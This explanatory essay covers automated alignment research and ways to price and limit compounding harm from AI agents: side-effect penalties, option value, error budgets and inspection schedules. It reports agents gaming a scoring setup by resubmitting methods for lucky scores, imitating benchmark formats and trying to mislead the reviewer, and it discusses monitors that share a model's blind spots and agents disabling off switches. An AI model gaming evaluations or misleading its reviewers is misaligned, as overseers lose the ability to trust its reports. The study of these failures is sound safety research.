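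For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results on a forum. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

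The researchers combined these with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a single zero makes the combined score zero. They rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also hid one safety benchmark from the agents.

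Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that the best methods closed 26 per cent of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy and 96 per cent for reward hacking, with the other problems in between. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly all cases, to Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations.

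The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. The agents outscored the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods receive scores with a typical random error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

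In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This resembles the plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. The winning method closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so the audit was no longer the independent check it had been in the main experiment.

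With benchmarks, people don't have to judge each of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks and decide what a good score implies about a system in use. The choice matters because when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. In one version of the paper, the safeguard is that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The other version's more cautious wording, "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", is more accurate because fallible people and models designed those tests.

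Moving human judgement from the methods to the benchmarks is still useful, because people can examine ten sets of benchmarks much more carefully than 1,601 methods. It also makes each benchmark more important, since a flaw in one can affect every method the agents develop with it. The methods had much in common too. For sycophancy, 98 per cent followed the same approach from earlier research, so if that approach has a side effect that no benchmark measures, nearly every sycophancy method may have it.

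Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer, but neither trick produced a method that reached the top three. The agents, the model that approved the code and the model that confirmed suspected cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the checks may have missed forms of cheating that all copies of the model tend to overlook.

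Agents also can't optimise for a benchmark that doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. They suggest training a model to forecast such failures from problems in earlier generations. That model would learn only from failures people had already found, so it could easily miss one that went unnoticed in every earlier generation.

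## Ways to charge for and limit compounding harm

Developers can limit even unforeseen damage by penalizing a system for the options it closes off, or by keeping a running total of its errors. Economists worked out how to price a lost option in the 1970s, while studying decisions about forests and wilderness.

### The price of a lost option

Suppose a company can delete an old archive now and save 10 units. If it waits a year, it will learn whether the archive is worth 18 units or nothing, which are equally likely. Deleting the archive then would save 8 units. Keeping it is worth 9 units on average, so a company that ignores what it will learn deletes it now. A company that plans to use the information will keep a valuable archive and delete a worthless one, so waiting is worth

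½ × 18 + ½ × 8 = 13

Deleting the archive now therefore costs 3 units compared with waiting.

Economists call this idea quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Henry used the example of a highway through the public forests around Paris in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). He proved that people who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

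Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the correction as a shadow tax on the irreversible act. The tax is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without learning, or 13 − 9 = 4. After the tax, deletion is worth 6 units and keeping the archive is worth 9, so even a company that uses averages correctly keeps the archive.

Christiano's charge already includes this loss if the aligned continuation learns and adapts. The charge for deleting the archive is then 13 − 10 = 3. An overseer who uses the average of 9 instead of 13 gets a charge of 9 − 10 = −1, so training would reward the deletion. After 1,000 similar deletions, the overseer would have recorded a gain of 1,000 units when the true loss was 3,000.

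An irreversible act can still be worthwhile. If deleting the archive now saved 14 units, the company should delete it. Waiting is also pointless if the company will learn nothing useful. If a review of the archive gives the right answer with probability q, waiting is worth about 4 + 9q units, so the review has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to justify the delay.

There are few estimates of how large this value is in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which this value mattered less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. In a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, the cost of committing a year early was more than 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay.

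Sometimes people can learn about a harm only by taking the risk. Suppose an AI tool brings 10 units of benefit a year but has a 30 per cent chance of also doing 40 units of damage a year. Its expected value in the first year is 10 − 12 = −2. If a year of use reveals any damage and people can then stop using the tool, the second year's expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, and the two-year total is 5. If they can't stop, the second year's expected value is also −2, and the total is −4.

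The example follows a model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024). The paper finds that when people learn from use, adoption should generally be faster if it is reversible. If it is irreversible, optimists should slow down, while pessimists may still want a limited trial. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) recommends gradual adoption, but in its model people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

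Online training is a form of learning from use, so the same argument supports it only while people can still stop. In the example, the ability to stop is worth 5 units, because without it the best choice is not to adopt the tool.

Option value is based on average outcomes, so it doesn't require risk aversion. A model specification reproduced in *SIGMA* (2026) goes further by instructing an AI system to accept a worse expected outcome in return for less variance when harm may be irreversible, while acknowledging that this has drawbacks. This extra caution may be sensible if the system's estimates are unreliable, but the archive example requires only correct arithmetic.

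### Penalties for lost possibilities

Calculating an option value requires a list of what might be learned and what each result would be worth. Developers of general-purpose agents rarely have such a list. Researchers in reinforcement learning have instead tried to measure how much an action reduces what the agent could do later, without assuming what people will want.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y by the best route. It is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if the route is long, and 0 if there is no route. The penalty for being in state c instead of a baseline state b is

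d(c; b) = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(c; y), 0)

The agent's reward is its task reward minus β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are ten states, travel time doesn't matter, and an action makes three of them unreachable. Then d is 0.3, and with β = 10 the agent takes the action only if it gains more than 3 units of task reward. The penalty lets an agent break eggs to make an omelette but discourages it from breaking a vase to save a few steps.

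Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals and calculate how much each action changes its ability to achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Here Q_i is the best long-run score the agent could get on goal i after an action, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the strength of the penalty. In simple simulated grids, five random goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that nobody had specified. The penalty also applies when an action increases the agent's ability to achieve these goals, because otherwise the agent would not be penalized for disabling its off switch.

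The choice of baseline has a large effect on behaviour.

| Baseline | Comparison | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase, collects its reward and puts the vase back where it will break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Delayed harm escapes the penalty unless the agent simulates what happens next |

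In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided the sushi and vase failures when they used the stepwise baseline. Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five grids, and the version that simulated delayed effects passed all five. An ordinary agent failed three, and relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed two.

These penalties still miss much of the harm in the earlier examples. In the orchard, skipping the watering is the same as doing nothing, so an agent that lets the trees die is not penalized. Krakovna and colleagues give the similar example of a car on a winding road. If doing nothing would cause a crash, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but such defaults are hard to define for every task.

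Switching off the company's backup also costs the agent very little, because both measures, like Christiano's aligned continuation, assume good behaviour from then on.

At the power station, relative reachability penalizes the first error most and the last error least, even though the last one causes the explosion. Suppose each of the 100 safety devices can be on or off, and nobody can switch one back on. Disabling the first device rules out half of the combinations, so the penalty is 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for the second device, about 0.001 for the tenth, and almost nothing for the hundredth. AUP does better here because it compares each loss with what the agent can still achieve. If the agent can achieve nothing after the explosion, the last error reduces every auxiliary score to zero and receives the full penalty of λ. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving valuable states more weight,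 but then somebody has to know which states are valuable.

The penalties can also stop an agent from doing its job. In Turner and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal earned 1 unit but ended the run, which reduced every auxiliary score to zero. The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished. Exact relative reachability is also hard to scale because it compares every pair of states, and 100 devices alone have about 10³⁰ combinations.

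Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five objectives, including a version of AUP, and puts the task reward last. This prevents a large task reward from outweighing the AUP penalty, but it may also prevent the agent from making the omelette. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict which states lead to later safety violations and penalizes the agent in those states, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. This would help at the power station if the model had been trained on enough simulated explosions.

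According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied dangerous actions by language-model agents in evaluations. *POLAR* (2026) instead checks each tool call while the agent works. An action with a direct inverse gets the full reversibility score, one with only a partial remedy gets a lower score, and one that irreversibly uses something up gets zero. The method can block an action and calculates a cumulative loss for the whole sequence. It depends on correct tool descriptions, and it would probably treat switching off a backup as reversible.

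### Learning when harm is not a sum

A penalty changes each action's score, but the total is still a sum of those scores. In *Online Learning for Global Cost Functions*, Even-Dar, Kleinberg and colleagues study learners whose total cost is not a sum over time. In each round, the learner divides a job among several machines and then finds out how much work each machine had to do. The total cost depends on each machine's accumulated load.

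Suppose a job takes two hours on machine A or one hour on machine B, and the learner can split it between them. To minimise total machine time, the learner should send everything to B, which will be busy for 300 hours after 300 jobs. If the goal is instead to minimise the hours on the busiest machine, the learner should send a third of each job to A, so that both machines are busy for 200 hours. The split avoids overloading B but uses 400 machine-hours instead of 300.

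The standard of comparison is the best fixed split in hindsight. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that average regret falls toward zero if three conditions hold:

- the cost is a convex function of the accumulated loads;
- the cost of the best fixed split is a concave function of the loads, which means that the straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph;
- both functions have bounded slopes, so a small change in load never causes a sudden jump in cost.

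With k machines and T rounds, average regret is then of order √(k/T). For two machines and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.014, ignoring constants.

The proof for costs such as the busiest machine's load divides the run into blocks. The learner's cost over the whole run is at most the sum of its costs in the blocks. The cost of the best fixed split for the whole run is at least the sum of the costs of the best split for each block. Total regret therefore can't exceed the sum of the regrets in the blocks, so a learner that does well in each block also does well overall.

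This fails for some concave costs. Suppose a factory puts its waste into two rivers, and the harm to each river is the square root of the waste it has received. Putting 100 tonnes into one river does 10 units of harm, while putting 50 into each does about 14. The factory should use only one river, but it doesn't know which one will be better in the long run.

The rivers look identical at first. If the factory sends at least a third of the waste to each river, it does at least 39 per cent more harm than necessary. If it puts most of the waste into river A, an opponent can arrange for each later batch to leave far more waste there than in river B. The factory then has to switch to river B, and both rivers end up polluted. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that an opponent can always force this kind of excess harm, however long the run.

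So superadditive harm does not by itself prevent learning. If the harm to each river were the square of its waste, two batches in the same river would do more harm than the sum of their separate harms, but the positive result would still apply. If the harm were the square root of the waste, the two batches would do less harm than that sum, but learning would fail. The learner must be able to balance earlier choices with later ones, and clean water in one river can't balance pollution in the wrong one.

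The positive result doesn't make the power station safe, because the station's cost function has a sudden jump. In a million decisions, 100 errors average only 0.0001 per decision, but the hundredth destroys everything. The theorem also compares the learner with a fixed split on the same sequence of loads, so, like standard regret, it leaves out any effect of earlier choices on later loads. Even-Dar and colleagues leave open exactly which cost functions allow regret to vanish.

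### Budgets for errors

Asking a mentor, training with MONA and choosing at random can all make a harmful action less likely, but none tracks how much harm has built up. Engineers who run online services often track accumulated downtime with an error budget. A target of 99.9 per cent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days, and a team that has used them up may postpone risky changes until the next period.

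A budget for a shared resource has to cover everyone who uses it. For a polluted river in the United States, regulators can set a total maximum daily load and divide it among the sources. The overloaded appeals office would need a similar limit across all ten companies.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, combine a running budget with a penalty based on AUP. Several overseers score each possible action and a safe default, and the penalty Δ is the sum of the differences between their scores. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of the action's usefulness. After each decision, the method updates λ:

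λ ← λ + η × (loss − α)

α is the target rate of violations and η is the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a decision without one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 decisions without a violation to offset each violation.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. The most thorough patch had a 50 per cent chance of containing a deliberate vulnerability. The quickest patch was always safe and served as the default. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch alongside a few random files from the project.

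| Target rate of vulnerable patches | Actual rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the safe default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No limit | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but a 5 per cent limit halved the number of solved problems. This overstates the loss of useful work, because more than half of the patches the agent used without a limit were vulnerable. In a text-based adventure game, a 15 per cent target reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent and left the agent's average reward about the same.

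The guarantee covers the rate of violations, so the permitted total still grows with use. After t decisions, that total is about αt plus a constant, where α is the target rate. If every violation at the power station disabled a device, a 5 per cent target would allow 100 disabled devices after about 2,000 decisions. Keeping the total below 100 over a million decisions requires a target below 0.01 per cent. In the software experiment, even a 1 per cent target left the agent only slightly more useful than the safe default.

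The method also has to observe each loss. If losses take up to 1,000 decisions to appear, the guarantee allows up to 1,000 more violations. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that reliable feedback is often scarce and that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

The overseers must also be able to tell harmful actions from the default. The newspaper editor gives both letters about the bypass the same score, so Δ is zero and no value of λ will correct the bias. The software problems in the experiment were separate, so a vulnerability in one never made the next more dangerous, and the experiment therefore tested control of an additive loss. Limiting compounding harm would require including each violation's later effects in the recorded loss.

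### Inspecting what has built up

At the power station with an unknown threshold, developers could recalculate the stake bound after each error and stop the system when it became too high. But a limit on each error can still allow a large total risk. If they allowed any error with an expected loss of at most 2 units, the 51st error would still be allowed, and by then the station would have a 51 per cent chance of having exploded. A limit of 10 per cent on the total risk would stop the system after ten errors, or about 1,000 decisions if 1 per cent of decisions are errors.

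An inspection that switches every device back on lets the system continue. If the station has once run with ten devices off and its threshold is fixed, it can do so again. The developers therefore take the 10 per cent risk only once, as long as each inspection happens before an eleventh device is off.

Since nobody sees the errors when they happen, the developers have to choose the interval between inspections in advance. Suppose an inspection takes as long as making 50 decisions.

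| Decisions between inspections | Chance that more than ten devices are off | Working time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 19,000 | 17% |
| 500 | 1.3% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 5% |

If the developers inspect every 1,000 decisions, the count exceeds ten errors in 42 per cent of intervals. This schedule would seem sufficient if they looked only at the average, which is ten. Halving the interval takes another 4 per cent of working time and makes counts above ten much rarer.

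These figures assume that the inspectors find every disabled device. If they miss one in each interval and it stays off, 11 devices will be off after 11 intervals, even if they find all the others. After every visit, the inspectors would still record all the devices as working. Developers therefore need to test the inspection itself, for example by reversibly switching off a few devices and checking whether the inspectors find them.
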